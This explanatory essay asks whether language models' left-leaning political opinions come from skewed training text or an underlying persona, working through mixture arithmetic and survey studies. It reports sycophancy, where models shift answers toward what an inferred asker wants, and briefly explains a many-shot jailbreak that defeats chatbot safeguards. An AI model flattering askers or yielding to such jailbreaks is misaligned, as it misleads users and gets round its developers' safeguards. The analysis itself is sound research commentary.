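# Skewed training text or an underlying persona: explaining why language models' opinions lean one way

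## Two explanations for opinions that lean one way

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to continue a piece of writing from very large collections of text. Researchers and journalists often ask these models for opinions on politics and morals. Compared with the general public's answers, the models' answers tend to lean consistently toward the views of Western, younger or left-leaning people. There is no agreement on why. One explanation is that the models learned from text written disproportionately by such people. Another is that the answers come from a single character with views of its own.

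In the summer of 2026, Schaul (2026) put political questions to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots for The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, arguments from both sides in 17 percent and only right-leaning ones in 3 percent. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, it backed higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care, in which one public insurer covers everyone, and opposed the death penalty, which most Americans support. Tax policy has no logical bearing on capital punishment, but in the United States people who give one of these answers tend to give the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception, presenting both sides in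 93 percent of cases. The test also covered only short answers, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* cautions.

Survey questions produce a similar result. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two political quizzes and 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. All six scored left of centre on both quizzes. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of the Pew questions, and on 75 to 82 percent of the 293 questions that divide the parties most.

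Developers build such models in two stages. They first train a base model only to predict the next piece of text in a corpus of material such as web pages, books and forum threads. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations, comparisons between better and worse replies, or rewards. Saying that the assistant's opinions lean requires a reference population to compare them with, such as US adults who answered the same survey. The deviation is the gap between the share of a model's answers that take a position and the share of the reference population that takes it. If 85 of 100 answers favour a policy that 60 percent of US adults favour, the deviation is 25 percentage points.

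The first explanation attributes the deviation to corpus skew, meaning that the training corpus over-represents text by some groups of people relative to the reference population. A base model that predicts its corpus well will reproduce opinions in roughly the proportions in which they appear there. The resulting views don't belong to any particular person, just as the average opinion in a telephone poll that reached too many pensioners doesn't.

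The rival explanation is that the model writes as a persona, a character with traits and views. If it writes everything as the same character, its answers on tax and the death penalty lean the same way because they are all that character's answers.

The two explanations predict different results under conditioning, which means giving the model text that indicates who is writing, so that its predictions shift toward that writer. Suppose the text opens as a letter from a retired farmer in Kansas. If skewed training text fully explains the lean, the letter should express the farmer's likely opinions instead of the usual mix, provided the training data contains enough text by people like the farmer. If the model has an underlying persona, some of the persona's own opinions would still appear in the letter.

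### Three things called a persona

Much of the disagreement is hard to follow because writers use "persona" for three different things.

One explanation is the default author, the kind of writer whose text a model predicts when the context does not show who is writing. A bare survey question could have come from almost anyone's web page, so a base model has to spread its predictions over all the people who might have answered it. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write that a base model behaves as though it first picked a plausible speaker, given the context, and then produced what that speaker would say. More context narrows the range of plausible speakers. The share that each group of authors contributes to the prediction is its mixture weight, and averaging over the groups with these weights gives the model's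 overall answer. According to Kang and colleagues, the mixture matches real people only if the corpus is representative of them.

Their experiments concern conversation, not political opinion, but they make the picture plausible. The experiments compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on dialogues between people and between people and chatbots. For the base models, human replies were about as predictable as the models' own output, as expected if both came from a similar mix of speakers. For the post-trained versions, their own output was very predictable and human replies were much less so.

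Post-training shapes the assistant character, the persona that chatbot users meet. Developers want it to be consistent from one conversation to the next. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the assistant's personality largely no longer depends on the context, whereas a base model's speaker changes with every new document.

The last and strongest sense is the unified persona, a single character that influences the model's output in all contexts, even when that character is not the speaker. It would show in the assistant's replies, in a villain's lines in a short story and in the farmer's letter.

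The default author is a product of the corpus, because the same program trained on different text would have a different one. It is therefore part of the corpus-skew explanation, which competes with the unified persona. A base model whose answers are consistent across many topics is no evidence for a unified persona, because people's opinions come in bundles. Once the first few answers in a questionnaire suggest a young, urban, left-leaning writer, a good predictor will produce the other opinions that such a writer usually holds.

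Post-training could give the assistant character a lean that the corpus lacks, without changing what the model writes in other voices. Results from chatbots alone, such as the 80 percent for GPT-5.5, therefore cannot show which explanation is right. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the stances of one model family, OLMo 3, leaned the same way at every stage of training, though the signal was weaker in its base models, as in other base models.

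### Who holds which view

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known account of the skew mechanism. It describes how some groups come to be overrepresented in text collected from the web. Young people and people in developed countries are more likely to have internet access. The corpus for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 Pew survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Moderation on the large platforms makes them less welcoming to marginalised groups. Automatic filters can skew the corpus further. Bender and colleagues argue that a word list designed to remove obscene pages also suppresses some writing by and for LGBTQ people.

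They concluded that English-language corpora over-represent white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views, but later audits did not find that lean in models. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also points to skewed training text, yet it reports a left-leaning alignment in every model it examined. It suggests that the likely source is progressive and socially liberal content in Western online text, and it takes the small differences between models as a sign that they all learned from the same skewed text. But developers also post-train their models in similar ways, so the similarity could come from either the training text or the post-training. And because skewed text could account for a lean in either direction, it does not explain much until somebody measures what the corpus contains.

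Others place the cause later in training. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) links the lean to alignment, the effort to make models behave in accordance with human values. On that reading, the lean belongs to the assistant character, and the training text may not be the cause.

The simulator view, which circulated among AI safety writers from 2022, holds that a language model has no single underlying character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gave this view an academic form. It treats a base model as a simulator that can play an unlimited number of characters, keeping many in play at once and dropping those that the conversation rules out. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without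 settling on an object, so regenerating the final reveal sometimes produces a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the same holds for character. In their view, a user who coaxes a chatbot into making threats has uncovered one more role from the corpus, and there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". This denial of a unified persona in base models is as direct as any in the literature, but it rests on examples and an argument about how prediction works, not on a measurement of opinions.

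Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, accept most of this picture and ask what post-training adds to it. They write for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In their account, a base model learns to simulate the many characters in its corpus, real and fictional, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. According to the version of *The persona selection model* on a discussion forum, pre-training, the stage that produces the base model, yields a distribution over possible personas. Each post-training example is then evidence about which persona the Assistant is. Hypotheses that predicted the desired reply gain weight, and the rest lose it. The result is still a distribution, which the conversation narrows further. On this account, one predicts a chatbot's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

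The persona explanation accounts for some odd results. Researchers trained a language model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as a nineteenth-century person would, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues mainly discuss examples of misbehaviour and displays of emotion, so applying the explanation to political opinion is an extrapolation, but it suggests how an assistant could come to lean one way without any political training. If post-training rewards careful, considerate, well-informed prose, and if the people who wrote such prose in the corpus were mostly left of centre, the assistant could pick up their politics along with their style. The lean would then be a trait of the assistant character, and its direction would come from the corpus.

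*The persona selection model* explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona across contexts, or that understanding the Assistant would fully explain a chatbot's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of a model's behaviour personas explain. On the operating system view, the language model is a neutral engine and all goals belong to the characters that run on it. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, an alien agent wears the Assistant as a mask. On the router view, which falls between these, a simple mechanism chooses which persona to use, and its choices may serve goals that no persona has.

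The actor view that Marks and colleagues describe comes closest to a unified persona. In this view, another human-like character plays the Assistant and may distort the part, much as an actor playing Hamlet might have the prince argue for higher pay for actors. They allow that even a base model could contain such an actor. They also describe "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits affect text in other voices. They offer this as one possible explanation for an experiment in which a post-trained model's preferences affected text in the user's voice, while its base model showed no such effect. Such leakage would start with post-training, so it could not explain a lean in a base model. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure which view is right. Researchers describe the hypothesis of a unified persona more often than they defend it, and none of these writers argues that base models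 have one with political opinions.

### What turns on the answer

One remedy for skewed training text is to change the data. Bender and colleagues want developers to curate their corpora and to seek out communities that the internet under-represents. Reweighting takes less work and makes the text of under-represented groups count for more during training. People who use base models to stand in for survey respondents can instead give the model the missing information about the writer. Kang and colleagues recommend life stories or samples of a person's own conversation, because a short list of demographic traits fits too many different people.

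If a persona explains the lean, the remedy is to work on the model's character. Marks and colleagues propose adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. They see the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, a document describing how the model should behave, as partly an attempt to create a new type of character for the model to draw on. This approach adds descriptions of what an AI is like to the training text, whereas the remedy for skew would add the opinions of people who are underrepresented in it.

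A developer who misdiagnosed the cause of the lean would waste effort on the wrong fix. Training on more text by rural conservatives should make a model better at writing as one, but an underlying character with fixed opinions could still influence what it writes. A developer who changes only the assistant's character may get an even-handed chatbot but leave the default author unchanged, which matters to anyone who uses the model to write in other people's voices or simulate a population.

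### The question as a source of the lean

Much of the lean may also come from how researchers ask the question. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* accepts that most leading models lean left but judges many of the studies methodologically poor, especially those that rely on multiple-choice questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared two ways of asking. On 75 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, 66 models agreed most with politicians on the left, and less the further right a politician stood. Barmettler then had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, and the leftward pattern did not carry over. Two of the models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks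 more like aversion to change than support for a political side.

The models' answers also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 most partisan of their Pew questions, adding one sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. When the asker identified as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93 percent. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models already assume the usual, anonymous asker is on the left. Asked to describe that person, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies, and asked which answer the person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher, the answers barely changed.

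Törnberg and Schimmel interpret the shift as sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. They support this by showing that the models that leaned furthest left at the outset also moved furthest right. That correlation is weak evidence, because it covers only six models and a model that starts further left has further to move to reach the same conservative answer. The shift itself is strong evidence against a persona whose opinions stay fixed whoever is asking. It is weaker evidence against skewed training text, because conservatives who ask for a view mostly ask other conservatives, and a model that had only learned how such exchanges go would shift in the same direction.

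## What each explanation predicts, worked through in numbers

If skewed training text explains a model's lean, the size of the lean on each topic can be calculated from each group's share of the text, its share of the public, and the fraction of its members who support the policy in question. The persona explanation has no such formula, since a character can hold any views. It does predict that the model's answers should be firm and change little with context.

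### The deviation of a pure predictor

A model that predicts its training corpus perfectly and has no other tendencies would produce a mixture of what different groups of authors would write. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on what language models memorise, expresses this mixture as a weighted sum with one term for each author or demographic group.

The same sum works for opinions. Divide the public into groups, for example by age or education. Let π_g be the share of the public that belongs to group g, and let μ_g,t be the share of that group that supports a policy on topic t. To find public support for the policy, multiply each group's support by its share of the public and add up the results. The model's prediction has the same form, except that each group counts according to w_g, the share of the text it wrote. Subtracting public support from the model's prediction gives the deviation:

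deviation on topic t = Σ_g (w_g − π_g) × μ_g,t

Σ_g means adding up the term for every group. A group that wrote exactly its share of the text adds zero to the sum.

The formula assumes that the members of a group who write hold the same opinions as those who don't. It also assumes that the model weights each group by its share of the text, which training does not guarantee. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that post-training on a known mix of two groups' answers exaggerated the majority's share on the questions the mix covered.

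Imagine a country with two groups of equal size, A and B. Members of A write more, so 65 percent of the text comes from them and 35 percent from B. The support figures for the two groups are invented, and the rest follows from them.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Support in group B | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Public support (A and B count equally) | 55% | 55% | 55% |
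| Model's prediction (A counts 65%, B 35%) | 62.5% | 59.5% | 61% |
| Deviation in percentage points | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

For policy 1, the model's figure is 0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 30 = 62.5 percent. The model leans toward A's side on all three policies, even though it has no persona. Adding more policies that A likes better than B does would only add more deviations in the same direction. Fifty left-leaning answers in a row are therefore much weaker evidence for a persona than they seem, because they could all result from one group having written most of the text.

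### Sharper predictions from skewed text

The formula also limits the lean that skewed text can produce. With two groups, A's excess weight of 0.15 equals B's shortfall, so the deviation is 0.15 times the difference in support between the groups. That difference is 50 points on policy 1, 30 on policy 2 and 40 on policy 3. The lean should be largest on the topics that divide the groups most, and it should vanish where they agree. If 90 percent of both groups want clean drinking water, every mixture of A and B gives 90 percent support.

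One set of weights has to fit every topic. The deviation on policy 1 fixes A's excess weight at 7.5 ÷ 50 = 0.15, which also determines the deviations on the other two policies. If a model deviated by 7.5 points on all three, policy 2 would require an excess weight of 0.25 and policy 3 one of about 0.19, so no single weight would fit. More groups mean more weights to adjust, so a test with ten groups needs at least ten topics before the weights can fail to fit.

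Pollsters use the same arithmetic to correct unrepresentative samples. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues used daily polls conducted on Xbox before the 2012 US presidential election. People aged 18 to 29 made up 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of voters, and men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of voters. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. The researchers grouped respondents by characteristics such as age, sex and state, estimated each candidate's support within every group, and averaged the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the electorate. The day before the election, the adjusted estimate was 0.6 percentage points from the result.

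If a model is a pure predictor of skewed text, the same repair should work on it. A researcher could ask the model to answer as a member of each group, then average the answers using the groups' shares of the public. In the invented country this gives 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 percent, the true figure. If an underlying persona distorted the model's answers for every group, reweighting the groups would not remove the distortion.

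Small differences in the weights from one topic to the next are no reason to reject the skew explanation. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) reports that even across seven surveys with identical designs and the same target population, the weighting factor for men relative to women ranged from 1.10 to 1.27.

### How one answer should change the next

The calculation so far treats each question as if it appeared alone in a new document. But in a questionnaire or a long post, the earlier answers are clues to who is writing. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) calls the link between a person's opinions "constraint" and defines it as how well we can predict one of the person's attitudes from another. For example, a person who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes steeply progressive income taxes and nationalising industries.

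Converse argued that the links between opinions are mostly social and only rarely logical. People learn which opinions go together because politicians and writers present them as packages, and the packages change. The American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of small-town Republicans when Converse was writing, but about eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. A language model can likewise learn these packages from which opinions appear together in its training text.

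In the invented country, members of A wrote 65 of every 100 documents that discuss policy 1, and members of B wrote the other 35. On average, 52 of A's documents and 10.5 of B's support the policy. If a document supports policy 1, the chance that its author belongs to A is therefore 52 ÷ 62.5, or 83 percent, up from 65 percent. The model should then predict support for policy 2 at 0.83 × 70 + 0.17 × 40, or about 65 percent, instead of 59.5 percent. If the document opposes policy 1, the chance that its author belongs to A drops to 35 percent, and predicted support for policy 2 drops to about 50 percent.

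The first answer thus shifts the predicted support in the second by about 15 percentage points, and the effect grows as answers accumulate. The model should predict support for policy 3 at 71 percent after support for the first two policies, and at 43 percent after opposition to both.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) showed with a small experiment that a network trained only on prediction can learn to make this kind of inference. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. A small neural network learned to predict 10,000 articles without seeing who had written them. Of the articles it then generated, 31 percent fitted the first type of author, 33 percent fitted the second, and 36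 percent fitted only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article.

Each article was written as if by one author, but the articles contradicted one another. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent beliefs. The encyclopedia is a toy example, but Andreas also describes an earlier experiment with real text. A network learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing the star ratings, and a single unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit's value.

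Across many separate documents, a predictor of this kind should give correlated answers on the three policies. In the invented country, 29 percent of generated documents would support all three and 11 percent would oppose all three. If the answers had the same averages but were independent, those figures would be 23 and 6 percent. The surplus on both sides comes from having authors of both kinds, so one character with settled views could not produce it.

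In principle, we can use data on real people to estimate how much one answer should shift the next. In the invented public, where A and B count equally, 62 percent of policy 1's supporters also support policy 2, compared with 47 percent of its opponents. The difference is again 15 points, so the skew in the text changes the average a good deal but barely affects the link between answers.

The people who write about politics, however, probably hold more tightly linked opinions than the public does. Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the electorate. On a coefficient that is 0 for unrelated opinions, the average link between two domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 in the public. Between a domestic and a foreign issue, it was 0.25 and 0.11. Some links also differed in direction. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education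 tended to favour an active role abroad, but voters who favoured such aid were less likely than other voters to do so.

If people who write political text resemble Converse's candidates more than his voters, a model that predicts their text will look more ideological than the public. Its answers will be more consistent with one another than most people's are, and explaining this doesn't require a persona either.

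Testing these links is harder than comparing averages. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, call matching the average answer to each question a low bar. They used Phi-3, a small post-trained model, and 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. They either instructed the model to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, or used versions trained further on Reddit posts by each group. The further training brought the average answers closer to real people's, but neither method reproduced the links between questions well. The correlation with the human pattern of links was 0.16 for the instructions and 0.09 for the further training, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data.

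This counts against treating a small chatbot as a faithful copy of its sources, whichever explanation of the lean is right. But Williams and colleagues asked the model each question separately and calculated the links from group averages, so their results cannot show whether one answer changes the next. Testing that requires complete questionnaires. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) describes a method for training a model on each respondent's full set of answers, so that later answers depend on earlier ones.

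### What a fixed character would do

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that people may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have the same values. A change in the values a model expresses between a legal memo and a chat is therefore evidence against an underlying persona, but a change in tone alone is not.

A character with settled views who supports policy 1 will say so almost every time, so the model's support should be close to 100 percent instead of 62.5. If the character supported all three policies, the deviation would be about 45 points on each, however much A and B disagree.

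Researchers can mistake a mixture for firm opinions if they record only the most likely answer. On policy 1, they would record "support" every time, even though its probability is only 62.5 percent. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely answers, has a similar but milder effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so 62.5 percent becomes about 74 percent. To test firmness, researchers therefore need the model's own probabilities, or many answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

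If the model has a fixed character, a planted answer should also have little effect on its later answers. Suppose a researcher writes "oppose" as the answer to policy 1 and lets the model continue. A pure predictor treats the planted answer as information about the author and lowers its estimate for policy 2 by 9 points. A model with a fixed character should keep its later answers the same, because the planted answer is just out of character.

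People behave more like the fixed character. In survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, Coppock and Green (2022) found that changing one attitude did not necessarily change related ones, even among respondents whose opinions were correlated. The parallel is loose, because persuading a person is different from planting an answer in a document. But people's opinions can be correlated even when changing one doesn't change the others, so correlated opinions and sensitivity to a planted answer need separate tests.

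The letter from the Kansas farmer may not clearly distinguish the two explanations. A unified persona's opinions should persist in the letter, but a pure predictor may also fail to match the named author's views, because it still assigns some probability to other authors. Suppose a description of the author is ten times as likely to fit a member of B as a member of A. The chance that the author belongs to B then rises from 35 to 84 percent, and predicted support for policy 1 is about 38 percent, 8 points above B's true figure of 30. A persona that always supports the policy and controls 11 percent of the output would produce the same 38 percent.

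Two further tests can separate these cases. The first supplies more text by the named author. If the evidence favours B by 100 to 1, the pure predictor's figure falls to 31 percent, while a persona with a constant influence would keep it near 38. The second names an author who shares the model's lean. If the evidence favours A by 10 to 1, the predictor gives 77 percent support for policy 1, slightly below A's 80 because B keeps some weight. The persona would raise the figure to 82. Most discussions of an underlying persona concern left-leaning models writing as conservatives, but tests with progressive authors could be just as informative.

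### Where the explanations overlap

A mixture and a persona differ in degree, because moving the weight step by step from B to A turns one into the other. The table shows the invented model at each step. The last column is predicted support for policy 2 after an answer of "support" on policy 1, minus predicted support after an answer of "oppose".

| Weight on group A | Predicted support for policy 1 | Deviation from the public | Effect of the first answer on the second |
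|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0 points | 15.2 points |
| 65% | 62.5% | 7.5 points | 14.6 points |
| 90% | 75% | 20 points | 7.2 points |
| 99% | 79.5% | 24.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 100% | 80% | 25 points | 0 points |

When all the weight is on A, the model writes as one type of author, and the first answer no longer affects the second. The deviations on the three policies are then 25, 15 and 20 points. These are still proportional to the differences between A and B, so proportionality cannot distinguish a moderately skewed mixture from a persona whose views are typical of A, but the size of the deviations can if the groups' shares of the text are known. A persona that is one particular member of A, with firm views, is a more extreme case of the same skew, with groups so small that each contains one person.

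Enough contrary evidence can also make a heavily weighted type unlikely. With 99 percent of the weight on A, opposition to all three policies still leaves an 84 percent chance that the author belongs to A. Three more equally telling answers would lower it to 23 percent. Marks and colleagues explain a known way of defeating chatbots' safeguards in similar terms: a long series of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests acts as overwhelming evidence that it complies with every request. One planted answer that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence for a persona, and twenty that change nothing would be much stronger evidence.

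A more serious weakness of the skew explanation is that the weights may differ between topics. Parents write more about schools than other people do, and gun owners write more about guns. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) applies this idea to simulating populations, weighting each group by how closely the question matches the group's description.

Letting the weights vary by topic is realistic, but it allows the explanation to fit almost any result. Suppose a model's support for the three policies were 75, 45 and 61 percent. No single weight fits all three figures, but varying weights fit them perfectly if group A wrote 90 percent of the text on policy 1, 17 percent on policy 2 and 65 percent on policy 3. With two groups, some weight will fit any figure between their levels of support. The explanation is then testable only if someone measures who wrote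 the text on each topic without looking at the model's answers, for instance by classifying documents in the training corpus.

Some survey results are hard to reconcile with the simple form of either explanation. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers were strongly biased and varied little on each topic, but that the bias changed at random from topic to topic. A mixture of authors with fixed weights should produce more varied answers, and a character with a recognisable ideology should be biased in a consistent direction.

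Even if the model supported policy 1 at 85 percent, above both A at 80 and B at 30, a mixture of finer groups could explain it. No weighting of A and B as whole groups could give 85 percent. But suppose that half of A are activists, who all support the policy, and the other half support it at 60 percent, which keeps A's average at 80. If activists wrote 70 percent of the text, the rest of A 20 percent and B 10 percent, the mixture would give exactly 85 percent.

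Survey researchers know this problem well. *Kpop* (2021) gives an example in which college-educated women are a quarter of the population and support a policy at 80 percent, while everyone else supports it at 20 percent, so overall support is 35 percent. A sample with the right proportion of women, but too many college-educated women, would show support at 42.5 percent. Weighting by sex doesn't change that figure because the proportion of women is already correct, but weighting by sex and education together brings it back to 35 percent.

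*On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) divides survey error into two parts. The first comes from people in some cells being more likely to respond than people in others. The second comes from a link between people's opinions and their decision to respond within each cell. Reweighting the cells does not change the second part, which can be large. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the systematic error.

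Text from the internet is especially exposed to this problem because people choose for themselves whether to write it. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, used Twitter posts to estimate support for the candidates in the 2020 US presidential election. They note that people often choose a platform because of their political preferences. One person may therefore post while another of the same age, sex and education does not, because their politics differ. Ordinary reweighting assumes that this does not happen, so Cerina and Duch added a correction for it.

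For language models, this adds a second term to the deviation, Σ_g w_g × (m_g,t − μ_g,t), where m_g,t is the level of support in the text that group g wrote. Suppose 80 percent of A's members support policy 1, but 90 percent of A's text does. The second term is then 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 points, and the deviation rises from 7.5 to 14. The second term can also produce a lean on topics where the groups agree on average. A failure of the proportionality test is therefore evidence against a particular division of the public into groups, but only weak evidence for a persona.

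Wang and colleagues dealt with the problem by using 176,256 very small cells, defined by party, ideology and previous vote as well as demographic traits. They point out that the respondents in a cell can reasonably be treated as a random sample only if the cells are fine enough, but that very fine cells contain too few people to give stable averages. A pollster can therefore divide only as far as the data allow, whereas a defender of the skew explanation can keep dividing until the groups fit any lean, unless measurements of the text set a limit.

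The most useful tests are therefore those in which the weights are measured independently, or in which the prediction does not depend on them.

| Test | Skewed training text | Unified persona | What limits the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the lean across topics | The same wherever the over-represented group is more supportive | The same if the character's views form a familiar package | Does not separate the two |
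| Size of the lean across topics | Proportional to the difference between groups, and zero where they agree | Follows the character's own views | A persona typical of one group also gives proportional leans |
| One set of weights for all topics | Fits, apart from small errors | Need not fit | Weights may vary by topic unless someone measures them |
| Answer outside the range of all groups | Impossible for the groups in question | Possible | Finer groups may have a wider range |
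| Repeated answers in new documents | Divided, with a surplus of consistent documents on both sides | Firm and nearly identical | Recording only the top answer makes a mixture look firm |
| One planted answer | Shifts later answers about as much as authors' opinions are linked | Little or no shift | A heavily weighted type of author also shifts little |
| Naming an author on the opposite side | Any remaining lean shrinks as more text by the author is supplied | A lean remains however much text is supplied | The corpus must contain enough text by similar people |
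| Naming an author on the same side | Falls slightly short of the author's views | Goes beyond them if the character is more extreme | Requires accurate data on the opinions of such authors |
| Averaging each group's answers by its share of the public | Restores public opinion | Leaves a lean | Writers may differ from the rest of their group |

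## Opinion surveys: whom models resemble, and on which topics

Most of the evidence on models' opinions comes from giving them surveys that people have already answered. Researchers can compare a model's answers with those of the people surveyed, whose age, income, religion and party are usually recorded. They can therefore check which groups the model's answers resemble, and whether these are the same groups on every topic.

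### From a questionnaire to a similarity score

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed a method that several later studies reuse. They compiled 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls of US adults, on subjects from guns and privacy to personal relationships, into a dataset called OpinionQA. They gave the model each question with lettered options and no other context. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so they could read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on. They left out the option of refusing to answer, which they analysed separately, and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100 percent. This gives a percentage for each answer, as in a poll.

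To compare the model's percentages with a group's, they numbered the options in order and calculated the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of probability one has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it moves, to turn one set of percentages into the other. The similarity score is the average, over all questions, of

1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

A score of 1 means identical percentages.

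Suppose people's answers to a question with four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", split 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If a model always answers "a great deal", 30 percent of the answers have to move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three steps to match it. The distance is 1 and the similarity 0.67. A model that gives every option 25 percent has a distance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.83, even though it favors no option.

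The score therefore depends on both which side the answers favour and how spread out they are. A model can score badly with a group it agrees with if its answers are less varied than the group's. It can also score well with a divided group just by splitting its answers evenly.

Researchers cannot see the probabilities behind many commercial models' answers, so they ask each question repeatedly and count the answers. A single answer does not show how firm a model's view is. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) lists some studies that drew one answer per question and others that drew six or more, as well as five ways of comparing the results with people's answers.

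### Sixty American groups

Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions expressed by nine language models with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. The models, all now several generations old, came from OpenAI and a smaller developer, AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and five had gone through post-training. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any of the models was. Most models resembled the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans resemble each other on climate change.

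The base models were closest to people with low incomes, to moderates, and to Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-paid, well-educated people, most of whom were not religious. The table shows the scores of one base model, davinci, and one post-trained model, text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
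| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The post-trained model is closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it is further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals. This is because it gave a single option more than 99 percent of the probability on most questions, whereas real Democrats disagree among themselves even about guns. Santurkar and colleagues also built exaggerated versions of each political group, in which nearly everybody gives the group's most common answer. The model's answers, including a 99 percent approval rating for Joe Biden, came close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates.

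The base models resemble poorer Americans, which one would not expect if affluent, educated people had written most of the corpus. But this resemblance may be weak evidence about who wrote it, because a model that spreads its answers evenly will be closest to whichever groups are most divided, as in the example with four options. Davinci's scores for the richest and poorest groups also differ by only 0.024.

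To explain the post-trained models' opinions, Santurkar and colleagues point to the people OpenAI hired to judge replies for InstructGPT, an early assistant. They were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. Their resemblance to the groups the models match is suggestive, but OpenAI had not published who judged replies for the models in the test. AI21's post-trained model still resembled the same groups as the base models, so post-training does not always have this effect.

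The averages could hide a model that is liberal on some topics and conservative on others. To check, Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 topics and found the group closest to the model on each. Their consistency score is the share of topics on which that group is also the closest overall, averaged over attributes such as income, religion and ideology. For an attribute with five groups, picking at random would score 0.2. The base models scored between 0.56 and 0.62, and the post-trained models between 0.39 and 0.58. So for every model, the closest group differed from the overall one on more than a third of topics, on average across attributes. A figure caption in the paper calls the base models less consistent, but the scores and the main text show the opposite.

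Some of this switching can occur even if each group has the same weight on every topic. Suppose that liberals wrote 55 percent of a corpus, moderates 25 percent and conservatives 20 percent. If 90 percent of liberals, 60 percent of moderates and 20 percent of conservatives support a policy, a pure predictor gives 68.5 percent support, which is closest to the moderates. If support for another policy among the same groups is 80, 30 and 30 percent respectively, the prediction is 57.5 percent, which is closest to the liberals.

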